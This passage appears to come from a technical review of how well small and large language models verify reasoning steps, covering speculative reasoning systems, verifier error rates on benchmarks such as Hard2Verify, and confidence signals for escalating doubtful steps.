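Liu and He call these figures accuracies and don't define them further. The overall figure may come from a different sample of steps. The figures could also be balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on steps that should pass with the accuracy on steps that should fail, regardless of how many there are of each. Balanced accuracies could produce numbers like these without contradiction.

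Even if the high-confidence figures are plain accuracies, they don't show good calibration. A calibrated model's verdicts are right as often as its probabilities indicate, so verdicts with a probability of 0.9 or more should be right at least 90% of the time. On that reading, DeepSeek's were right 81% of the time and Qwen3's 87%. Both models would be overconfident on the verdicts ConfSpec relies on, DeepSeek's by at least nine points.

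The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that confident verdicts are right more often than unconfident ones. That is enough for ConfSpec, because its designers can raise the threshold until accuracy stops falling. But they can't infer the error rate from the score. A threshold of 0.9 doesn't mean that at most one in ten of the verdicts that stand is wrong, and measuring the actual error rate requires testing against the target model.

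The qualification about a "competence range" doesn't justify the stronger claim, because Liu and He offer no way to identify the range apart from the confidence score itself. A confident mistake could always be counted as falling outside it. They list the score's reliability on other models and tasks among their limitations. Their calibration figures also omit AIME24, where errors at a threshold of 0.8 did the most damage.

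### Why the answers survive the disagreements

For the DeepSeek pair, 61% of verdicts are high-confidence, and 19% of those contradict the target model. Taken at face value, these figures mean that almost 12% of all checks end in a verdict the target model would have reversed. The figure for Qwen3 is 11%. Yet the DeepSeek pair's accuracy on MATH500 is almost the same with ConfSpec (92.35%) as without it (92.43%).

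A solution with 40 checks would have four or five disagreements of this kind. If they reduce final accuracy by less than one percentage point, each one can spoil the answer only about once in 460 times, so nearly all of them must be harmless.

Some of the small model's errors are wrong rejections, which are harmless apart from the extra time they take. In others, the small model accepts a sound step that differs from the target model's version, such as an extra check of an earlier result. The experiment counts this as an error, but the solution is no worse. Liu and He don't separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

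The target model can also correct real mistakes later, as Pan and colleagues rely on it to do, because it still writes the steps whose drafts fail the check.

On easy problems, the draft model's steps may be good enough most of the time. When Fu and colleagues accepted half of all drafts at random on GSM8K, accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 88.3%. A system can therefore score well on such a benchmark with a poor verifier. On MATH500, the DeepSeek draft model agreed with the target on only 56% of verdicts, yet the system still got 81.9% of the answers right with it as the only verifier.

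For this reason, final accuracy on easy problems is weak evidence that a verifier works. On AIME24, which is harder, accepting the small model's verdicts with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 reduced accuracy from 68.8% to 49.4%. If those verdicts were calibrated, between 80% and 90% of them would have been right. Either they were right much less often than that on hard problems, or their errors fell on steps that decided the answer.

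### What the large model still has to write

ConfSpec reduces waiting time but not the amount the target model writes, and the target model's versions of any steps after a rejection go unused. If each draft has an even chance of passing, a round adds about 1.9 steps to the solution on average, even if the system reuses the target model's version of the rejected step. The target model writes five steps in that round, or about 2.6 for each step kept.

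*Vanguard* (2026), a paper on agents that work from images, points out that SpecReason is more efficient because the large model writes only the rejected steps. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the small model wrote between 37% and 80% of the steps. The saving is large, but both later groups observed a loss of accuracy.

For someone who pays by the large-model token, ConfSpec would probably cost more than running the target model alone. For someone who owns the hardware, the comparison depends on GPU time. Liu and He ran the target model on two GPUs and the draft model on a third. At a speedup of 1.68, this setup uses about 11% less GPU time per problem than the target model alone on two GPUs. At the Qwen3 pair's speedup of 1.30, it uses 15% more.

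## When a small model's checks become unreliable

When ConfSpec used the small draft model as its only verifier, it lost many correct answers, even though the draft model could compare every step with the target model's version. Most verifiers have no such version to compare against. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested verifiers of this kind in an experiment large enough to separate the effects of the problem's difficulty, the strength of the model being checked and the verifier's ability.

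Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem and also verified solutions by all 15 models. There were 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning about short texts. They measured a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it. The verifiers wrote an explanation and then a verdict on the whole solution rather than on individual steps.

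### Hard problems and wrong rejections

As problems became harder, verifiers accepted a steadily smaller share of correct solutions in all three domains, while the share of incorrect solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, quotes a wrong rejection rate of 0.6% in the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% in the hardest.

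The main reason seems to be that a verifier without a reference tends to solve the problem itself and compare answers. In one test problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball into hers. The bags end up alike if Bob returns either of the two balls that now share a colour, so the chance is 2 in 6, or 1/3. A 3-billion-parameter model got this right. GPT-4o, as the verifier, assumed that Bob had to return the very ball Alice had moved, put the chance at 1/5 and rejected the solution. (Even on that assumption, the chance is 1/6.)

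To find out how common this is, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrong rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. Some of the others may not be verifier errors, because the experiment counts rejecting a solution with the right answer as wrong even when the solution's reasoning is bad. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 of the 154 pieces of model reasoning with a correct final answer contained an error.

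A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options, A is correct, and the verifier answers B. It rejects every correct solution and, if the incorrect solutions are split evenly between B and C, accepts half of those. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, against 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues explain balanced accuracies below 50% on their hardest text-reasoning problems this way. In mathematics, where the possible answers are unlimited, two wrong answers seldom coincide, so the effect disappears.

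### Strong authors and wrong acceptances

Verifiers were more likely to accept an incorrect solution when a stronger model had written it. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its verdicts on correct solutions changed far less. The same pattern held for nearly every verifier in all three domains.

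Zhou and colleagues compared models only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, using one incorrect solution per model and problem, so the drop isn't due to stronger models failing on harder problems. It comes from the kind of mistakes they make. GPT-4.1-mini searched more than 98,000 incorrect solutions for self-contradictions, basic mathematical slips and missing final answers, and found fewer of these in stronger models' solutions.

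A weak model's errors can be easy to detect. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the chance that two numbers, each picked from the first six primes, have an even sum. It noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the chance is 100%. A verifier can reject this solution without knowing the correct answer (13/18) because the solution contradicts itself. When a strong model overlooks a case, the rest of its solution tends to be consistent with the omission, so the verifier has no such contradiction to find.

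Faulty answer keys might contribute to the drop, since a strong model that disagrees with the key is more likely to be right than a weak one. But they can't explain most of it. If the verifier caught real errors equally well in both models' solutions, the rate would fall from 68% to 17% only if three quarters of the Qwen3-32B solutions marked incorrect were correct.

At these rates, checking helps little when the author is strong. Suppose one author is wrong 50% of the time and another 10%, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from both, with true negative rates of 68% for the first author and 17% for the second. Keeping only the accepted solutions reduces the share that are wrong from 50% to 25% for the first author, but only from 10% to 9% for the second. Measured gains follow the same pattern. On moderately easy mathematics problems, filtering solutions with GPT-4o reduced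 the gap between a 9-billion-parameter author and a 27-billion-parameter one from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, and the strongest authors gained little.

This relationship works in favour of speculative reasoning, because the weaker model writes the drafts, but against oversight, where the stronger model writes the reasoning.

### Where a stronger verifier helps

If weak verifiers fail, the obvious remedy is to use a stronger one. Over all problems together, models that solved more also verified better, in a nearly straight line. Sorting the problems by difficulty breaks up that line:

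| Average success rate of the 15 models | Effect of a verifier's greater ability to solve the problems |
|---|---|
| 80–90% (easy) | Accuracy rises, most sharply once the verifier solves about 90% |
| 40–50% (medium) | Accuracy rises steadily |
| 10–30% (hard) | In mathematics, accuracy levels off near 65%; in the other domains, it hardly rises at all |

Of the mathematics problems with success rates of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as verifiers.

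Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. GPT-4o's advantage was small on the easiest problems, where there was little left to improve, and also on the hardest. In both groups, filtering with either model raised the share of correct solutions by ten percentage points or less. GPT-4o was clearly better on problems just below the hardest group. Escalation therefore seems to help most in the middle of the difficulty range, and on the hardest problems the larger model's checks may be hardly better than the smaller model's.

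The levelling off may not hold for stronger models. "Hard" here means hard for these 15 models, and the best of them solved at most about 60% of the hard problems. Zhou and colleagues think that reliable verification requires a high level of solving ability, which none of their models reached on these problems. If so, a newer model that solves nearly all of them should verify them well too. The experiment does show that escalating achieves little when the stronger verifier can't reliably solve the problems itself. ConfSpec's large gains from escalation on AIME24 don't contradict this, because its stronger verifier had already written a version of the step and that verifier's verdict was correct by definition.

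### Judging single steps

Findings about how well verifiers judge whole solutions may not hold for individual steps, and researchers have built separate benchmarks for steps. In 2024, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues released ProcessBench, in which a verifier must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. Its problems range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad level, but most have short final answers, and the solutions come from models that were at most moderately strong by 2025 standards.

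Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the task much harder in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which call for proofs. Annotators, most with advanced degrees, judged all 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong. Under their strict marking, a step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, whereas Balcan and colleagues' definition would allow either verdict.

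Pandit and colleagues score verifiers by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 0, although its balanced accuracy is 50%.

| Verifier | Balanced F1, all steps | Balanced F1, first wrong step | Wrong steps accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 | At most 21 |
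| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 45.3 | 43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.0 | 50.8 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.8 | 26.8 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 34.3 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.4 | 16.4 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8 | 16.0 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 2.5 | 90 |

The last column is calculated from the published balanced accuracy and balanced F1. These scores determine a verifier's two error rates, but not which one is for wrong acceptance and which is for wrong rejection. Pandit and colleagues report that wrong acceptance is the higher rate for the weaker verifiers. For GPT-5, the table lists the higher rate as an upper limit on wrong acceptance.

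Model size is a poor predictor of these scores. Qwen3-8B did as well as Qwen3-32B, and gpt-oss-20B did far better than models three times its size. The lowest-scoring models come from an older generation that doesn't reason at length before answering. ProcessBench scores are also a poor predictor. Llama-3.3-70B had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, and a 72-billion-parameter process reward model fell from 78.3 there to 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

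Qwen2.5-7B, the judge in Lookahead Reasoning, did well when comparing two versions of a step. On Hard2Verify, which has harder problems and provides no reference, it accepted about 84% of the correct steps and 87% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts did not separate the two. The tests differ in more than the reference, but the contrast supports treating the ability to judge whether two steps agree as separate from the ability to judge whether a step is correct.

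A typical verifier failure in Hard2Verify is accepting an incomplete argument as complete. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter verifier, accepted both steps.

Pandit and colleagues also report that models judge a larger share of steps correctly than they write correctly, and take this as a hopeful sign that verifiers needn't be as strong as the models they check. But this is a low standard, because a verifier that accepts every step without checking it is right about every step that was written correctly, and so matches the accuracy of the model that wrote them.

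Scores for finding the first wrong step need some allowance for disagreement about where an error begins. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, two independent sets of labels agreed on whether a piece of reasoning contained an error in 79.3% of cases. Where both named a first wrong step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% by chance. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes one difficulty for verifiers that check a solution in order. A faulty step may look plausible until its consequences appear, so the verifier may reject only a later step, after a step-level system has already accepted the faulty one.

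Some newer models have not beaten the 2025 scores. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the original Hard2Verify prompt to GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3 over all steps, about the same as GPT-5. With their own, more elaborate prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, and open models scored roughly 50 to 70. Of the steps Opus marked as wrong, 82% were wrong, but it missed 37.5% of the wrong steps. On DeltaBench, a larger collection that also includes code and general reasoning, Opus scored 58.4 and single runs of gpt-oss-120B scored between 53 and 56.

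### The lean towards acceptance

Weak verifiers on Hard2Verify fail mainly by accepting incorrect steps. As their overall scores fall, their true positive rates approach 100% and their true negative rates approach zero. Some much stronger models showed the same bias toward accepting in proof-checking tests from 2026.

For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with doctoral-level training mark 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and graduate mathematics. The table gives the error rates of six verifiers on whole proofs.

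| Verifier | Valid proofs rejected (%) | Invalid proofs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 4.8 | 61.3 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 4.8 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 62.1 |

These rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary batch of proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which repeated checks by Intern-S2 had disagreed and discarded the obvious cases. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second in the study at writing undergraduate proofs and gpt-oss-120B ranked last, but their error rates as verifiers are nearly the same, so being able to write a proof doesn't ensure that a model will check one critically.

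A verifier can reject flawed reasoning by luck. When Kong and colleagues counted a rejection as correct only if the verifier also identified the flaw and explained it properly, the average true negative rate fell by 12.3 percentage points.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, give a more favourable account of small verifiers. They tested open models with 20 billion to 122 billion parameters against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on human-graded olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy ranged only from 76.6% to 87.7%. But nearly all of the gap came from accepting incorrect proofs, which the smaller models did 13.3 percentage points more often, while the rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by 1.1 points. The smaller models were also up to 25% less consistent across three checks of the same proof.

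Naik and colleagues describe two ways a verifier can accept a flawed proof. It may repeat the faulty argument and approve it, or it may supply a missing justification itself and credit the proof with it. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the first failure in Qwen3-8B's checks of single steps. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the verifier reviewed the step without redoing the subtraction.

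Such failures don't always mean that the model lacks the necessary mathematics. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* examines flawed solutions that the same verifier accepted on some attempts and correctly rejected on others. It compares the verifier's internal activity between the two kinds of attempt, just before the verifier wrote its check of the wrong step. Adding the average difference to the verifier's activity at that point made it stricter, so its inclination to accept is at least partly settled before it writes the check. The stricter verifier caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions.

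Instructions have a similar effect. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120B find known errors, and together 12 prompts exposed 137 of 140. One of the most useful was an instruction to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial, which uses the model's habit of filling gaps to detect errors. But the best single prompt found only 108 of the errors, and some prompts led the model to reject more than a third of correct proofs. The model can therefore recognize most of these errors, but one quick check may not find them.

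Verifiers also lean toward accepting wrong answers when they have a known answer to compare with. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which a language model checking answers to MATH-500 wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses and wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based program on the same benchmark wrongly accepted none and wrongly rejected 10.4%. Such programs typically reject a correct answer because they don't recognize an equivalent way of writing it. Gupta and Joshi also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that verifiers can accept responses containing no reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time.

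Some verifiers instead err mainly by rejecting correct work. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, AceMath-7B-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, wrongly accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In Kong and colleagues' test, nearly all of GPT-5.5's wrong rejections were due to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as an error. In one batch of 222 model-written checking programs in *VerifierBench* (2026), about a third rejected every case they were given, and those programs accounted for more than 93% of all wrong rejections. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it.

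The lean toward acceptance may also be consistent with Zhou, Xu and colleagues' finding that difficulty mainly raises wrong rejections, because the verifiers are checking different things. Their problems have short final answers, so a verifier can work out its own answer and reject any that differs. A proof has no final answer to compare, so the verifier has to follow the argument, and a coherent argument is easy to accept.

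### Checks that reason at length

The ConfSpec verifier gives its verdict in a single token. A verifier that first reasons through the step can redo the calculation. On Hard2Verify, raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B from low to high increased its balanced F1 over all steps from 59.7 to 70.9, and the same change raised gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort checks by gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement, presumably because the quick checks tend to miss the same errors, which voting can't correct.

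Zhou, Xu and colleagues repeated their experiment with two Qwen3 models that reason at length. Longer reasoning made the models better at catching errors on easier problems, but they still rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder and missed more errors when a stronger model had written the solution.

Greater reasoning effort also stops improving accuracy at some point. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 had the same balanced F1 of 76.0 at its two highest effort settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort had the highest balanced accuracy in Naik and colleagues' comparison, although greater effort did make the models' verdicts more consistent. If a verifier leans towards a verdict before it starts to write, some of the extra text may only justify that verdict.

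Long checks are also a problem for any system that checks steps to save time. In Wang and colleagues' test, Opus 4.6 at high effort wrote about 14,500 tokens to check each Hard2Verify solution, or roughly 1,560 tokens for each of the solution's 9.3 steps on average. In a separate sample of another model's reasoning on AIME problems, steps averaged only 85 tokens.

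## Confidence signals for deciding which steps to escalate

Escalation relies on a confidence score to pick out doubtful steps. The quality of that score is separate from the verifier's accuracy.

### Calibration, sharpness and ranking

Suppose three verifiers check the same ten steps, seven good and three bad, and each gives every step a probability of being good. A verifier accepts a step if that probability is at least 0.5. Its confidence is the probability it gives its own verdict, so if it gives a step a 0.01 probability of being good, it rejects the step with 99% confidence.

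| Step | Right verdict | Constant verifier | Overconfident verifier | Good verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Accept | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 7 | Accept | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Reject | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Reject | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | Reject | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A verifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The constant verifier is perfectly calibrated because it gives all ten steps 0.70 and seven of them are good. The overconfident verifier has 99% confidence in every verdict but is right only seven times out of ten. Expected calibration error is a common measure of this mismatch. It is calculated by grouping verdicts of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

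Sharpness is how often the scores lie near 0 or 1, whether or not they are right. Ranking ability is whether right verdicts get more confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| | Constant | Overconfident | Good |
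|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts out of ten | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Sharp? | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Steps escalated at a threshold of 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Errors left if the strong verifier is always right | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The constant and overconfident verifiers are equally accurate, and neither score helps. One escalates everything and the other nothing.

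Confidence scores can lose their calibration and still rank steps correctly. If we halved the good verifier's confidence in every verdict, a threshold of 0.45 would escalate the same two steps as before. But we would have to find that threshold by testing, and it might not suit the next set of problems. With calibrated scores, we can interpret a threshold before any testing. Liu and He's threshold of 0.9 couldn't be interpreted this way, since their small models appear to have been overconfident.

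Choosing a verifier by accuracy can favor one that approves every step and so never finds an error. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model check 1,152 solution steps, of which about 11% were wrong. Approving every step would have been right 88.9% of the time, while the model was right 83.8% of the time when it answered directly and 77.4% when it reasoned first. Yet the model was best at finding errors when it reasoned first, with an F1 score of 0.400, compared with 0.352 for direct answers and zero for approving every step. F1 here combines the share of flagged steps that are wrong with the share of wrong steps that get flagged.

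### Signals from writing the step

The draft model computes a probability for every token it writes, so finding a step's mean log-probability doesn't require running the model again. But the mean can hide a single improbable token. Suppose a step has 20 tokens, of which 19 have probability 0.99 and one, a wrong digit, has probability 0.05. Its mean log-probability is −0.16, the same as for a sound step whose tokens all have probability 0.85. The minimum token log-probability distinguishes the two steps, and SpecGuard, the system in *From Tokens to Steps*, uses this minimum.

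A token can also have a low probability because several words would fit. When "So", "Thus" and "Hence" would all do, they share the probability and none can have one near 1, however safe the mathematical step is. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the largest logit. Logits are the raw scores that a model computes for each token before rescaling them into probabilities, so several good words can have high logits at once. On MATH500, the largest logit worked better than the largest probability or the entropy when the system called the large model often, but all three worked about equally well when it called the large model rarely.

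These signals measure how predictable the text is, which can have little to do with whether it is right. In *Vanguard*'s test on phone tasks, picking the most probable of four drafted actions gave 29.7% correct steps, while picking one at random gave 32.4%. Also escalating 39% of the steps to the larger model raised the 29.7% to only 33.1%, while escalating a random 39% would have given about 38.8%.

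A system can also have the draft model write the step several times and check whether the versions agree. This requires a way to recognize equivalent steps, and it misses any mistake that recurs in every sample. Agreement also depends heavily on the task. In *Vanguard*, all four samples gave the same action on 63% of household-robot steps but on only 8% of phone steps. Requiring full agreement on the phone tasks sent 93% of steps to the target model. SpecGuard instead converts up to 16 versions into embeddings, keeps the one most similar to the others, and uses other signals to decide whether to accept it.

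### Signals from a separate check

A system can also ask a model whether the step is right and read the probability of a "yes" or "no" token, as ConfSpec does for agreement. Some systems rescale the two probabilities to add up to one, so 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" become 0.75 and 0.25. The score depends on how the question is phrased. *Vanguard* reports that success on web tasks fell from 66.6% to 64.6% when the experimenters asked whether an action was a mistake and subtracted the score from one.

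Ye and colleagues let the verifier reason first and then measure how far its reasons disagree. For each step, the model writes ten critiques with a sampling setting that makes them varied, and each critique ends in a verdict. The system averages the probability of an error over the ten to get p, then computes the entropy

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

High entropy marks a step for escalation. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.1, and 0 when every critique returns the same verdict with certainty.

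Critique entropy had an AUROC of 0.680, against 0.521 for random scores. If one right and one wrong verdict were picked at random, the wrong one would get more confidence about a third of the time. P(True), an established method that asks the model to assess its own verdict after seeing ten alternatives, had an AUROC of 0.329, so it usually gave more confidence to the wrong verdicts. Reversing its scores would give 0.671, almost the same as critique entropy. Neither method suits a system meant to save time, since each needs about ten extra answers from a 72-billion-parameter model for every step.

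A model other than the one that wrote a step, such as a process reward model, can also judge it, but this judge can fail on unfamiliar material. Lee and colleagues tested reward-guided decoding with a reward model trained on the output of Qwen2.5-Math. When Qwen2.5-Math wrote the steps, the system had the best average accuracy on mathematics of any they tried. With Google's Gemma models, it scored 43.8%, while the large model alone scored 44.9%, and it saved less than 1% of the computation.

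A reward model can also give a high score to a wrong step on familiar material. In one example from *From Tokens to Steps*, the problem is to find the total number of gems in a chest of 175 diamonds, 140 rubies and 280 emeralds. The draft model got 535 instead of 595. The reward model scored this wrong sum 0.9615 and each of the three correct steps before it 0.9621.

### Signals from inside the model

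When a language model processes a token, it draws on earlier tokens in proportions called attention weights. SpecGuard multiplies these weights through the model's last three layers to estimate how much of each new token traces back to the problem or to accepted steps. The step's grounding score is the lowest of its tokens' estimates. A low score suggests that the step introduced something with no source, but the score doesn't measure whether the model used its sources correctly. For example, the false sum of gems uses the right three numbers and still gets the total wrong.

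*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) scores solutions using the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each token before choosing the next one. A network with about two million parameters takes the hidden state at the end of each step and gives the whole solution one score. To train it, Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions to each problem, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and penalized the network when a wrong solution scored close to or above a right one.

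Using this network to choose among eight solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter generator gave 86.3% accuracy on GSM8K, and its AUROC for ranking solutions to the same problem was 0.714. A network of similar size that read only the text reached 82.2% accuracy, and its AUROC of 0.519 was barely above chance. The hidden states seem to hold information about correctness that a small network can't easily recover from the text.

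The network's scores aren't probabilities. Training compares only solutions to the same problem, so adding 5 to every score on one problem wouldn't change the penalty. A threshold that suits one problem may therefore be wrong for another.

The signal is also weaker in the middle of long reasoning. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, the AUROC was 0.884 when the network read only the answer written after the reasoning, but 0.672 when it read the reasoning as well. Li and Zhu suggest that the states during reasoning often reflect ideas the model later abandons. A system that chooses among finished solutions can easily work around this, but a step-level system has to decide before the reasoning is finished.

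### Two routing systems

Lee and colleagues built STEER, a routing system that uses the largest-logit signal. It averages the largest logits over a step and, for mathematics problems, counts only the mathematical tokens. It then fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores of all the solutions in progress, one for confident steps and one for unconfident steps, and computes the probability that each score belongs to the confident curve. If this probability reaches a threshold, the small model writes the next step; otherwise, the large model does.

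That probability is relative to the step's batch. A batch of only bad steps could still divide into two groups, and STEER would treat the better-scoring group as confident. STEER also leaves the doubtful step in place, except at the start of a solution, so the large model has to repair the error or build on it.

The table gives average accuracy in percent. The mathematics tests are MATH500, AIME and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. The other tests cover planning, questions that combine several facts, and puzzles with unfamiliar rules. The "random" column gives the accuracy expected from sending randomly chosen whole problems to the large model, using the same total computation as STEER.

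| Models and tasks | Small model | Large model | STEER | Random | Computation saved against large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion), mathematics | 36.2 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 42.4 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 and 7 billion), mathematics | 35.3 | 38.7 | 39.3 | 37.1 | 38% |
| Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion), other tasks | 47.8 | 63.4 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion), other tasks | 27.9 | 54.0 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 30% |

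Using the confidence score instead of random assignment raises accuracy by one to three points. With this gain, STEER matches the large model on mathematics but falls five to nine points short on the other tasks. Its headline result is 20% higher accuracy on AIME with 48% less computation, but the 20% is a relative gain, from 8.33% to 10.0%, or two more problems out of 120. With the Gemma models, accuracy on the same problems fell from 17.5% to 15.8%.

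SpecGuard judges the step it has just drafted and replaces it if it fails. It rescales the log-probability and grounding scores to run from 0 to 1, then accepts the step if

0.3 × log-probability score + 0.7 × grounding score ≥ 0.7.

*From Tokens to Steps* describes this as requiring a step to be both confident and grounded, but with these weights, a step with the maximum grounding score passes even if its log-probability score is zero. The paper's formal guarantee limits how often the system rejects a correct step, but it only assumes a limit on how often the system accepts an incorrect one.

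With Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, SpecGuard averaged about 73% over four mathematics benchmarks, against 71.3% for the target model alone. Without the attention-based grounding score it averaged 71.2%, so attention seems to add something to log-probability. Some of the gain comes from sampling, since the full system draws 16 candidates for each step. SpecGuard with a single draft averaged 72.2%, and majority voting over the target model's answers gave 72.5%. The reported time saving of about 11% is relative to reward-guided decoding, so it doesn't show that SpecGuard is faster than the target model alone.

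### Judges at equal escalation rates

A judge can look accurate by sending nearly every step to the larger target model, so a fair comparison of judges has to hold the escalation rate fixed. *Vanguard* does this for agents that act from images, where each step is an action such as clicking an element on a web page. A 2-billion-parameter draft model proposes four actions, and a judge estimates the probability that each is right. The system keeps the most probable action if its probability reaches a threshold. Otherwise, an 8-billion-parameter target model generates the step.

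The experimenters chose Jev, a closed commercial model from TypeSafe AI, as their judge. They compared it with other judges of the same drafts, setting the other judges' thresholds on development data so that each would escalate about as often as Jev did. On the test set, Jev escalated 24% of web steps, 19% of phone steps and 28% of household-robot steps. The table gives the percentage of correct steps.

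| Judge | Web (Mind2Web) | Phone (AndroidControl) | Household robot (EB-ALFRED) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, draft model alone | 43.2 | 32.4 | 60.6 |
| None, target model alone | 63.8 | 48.8 | 74.2 |
| Draft model checks itself | 55.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 |
| Target model, grade from 0 to 9 | 62.8 | 44.2 | Not reported |
| Target model, Jev's question | 65.3 | 44.0 | 70.8 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, Jev's question | 66.6 | 49.0 | Not reported |
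| Jev picks the draft, random escalation | 58.9 | 45.1 | Not reported |
| Jev | 66.6 | 51.0 | 77.4 |

The row with random escalation shows how much the confidence score contributes to routing. Jev picks the same drafts in both cases, but escalating by its score instead of at random adds 7.7 points on the web tasks and 5.9 on the phone tasks. Of the 432 web steps that Jev escalated, the target model corrected a wrong draft on 189, and 55 of the discarded drafts were right. Random escalation would be expected to produce about 71 corrections and discard 248 correct drafts.

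The draft model's checks of its own actions are the least accurate of the model judges on all three tasks. A specialized judge can be even worse. In a separate comparison on the phone tasks, a process reward model trained on visual reasoning reached 30.9%, less than the draft model achieved without a judge.

Jev's lead over the target model working alone is statistically significant on the web and household tasks but not on the phone tasks, where it averaged only one point over three random draws of the drafts. Jev can beat the target model because the draft model gets four attempts at each step and is sometimes right where the target model is wrong.

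When asked Jev's question, the target model gave nearly all its probability to either "yes" or "no". On the web tasks, its score for the chosen draft was above 0.95 on 77% of steps. Only 62.8% of steps had a correct draft among the four, so at least 18% of those near-certain approvals were wrong. The target model's expected calibration error was 0.282, close to that of the overconfident verifier in the ten-step example, while Jev's was 0.106.

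Such scores make a threshold hard to use. On one set of web tasks, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.94 increased the share of escalated steps only from 16% to 23%. On the phone tasks, escalating 20% of steps required a threshold of 0.047, which means accepting actions that the target model scored as 5% likely to be right.

The comparison can't separate the effect of Jev's calibration from that of its ability. On the web tasks, the badly calibrated target model came within 1.3 points of Jev once it had a suitable threshold. On the household tasks, where it did much worse, its ranking was also much worse, with an AUROC of 0.666 against 0.859. Better ranking could explain much of the difference between the judges.

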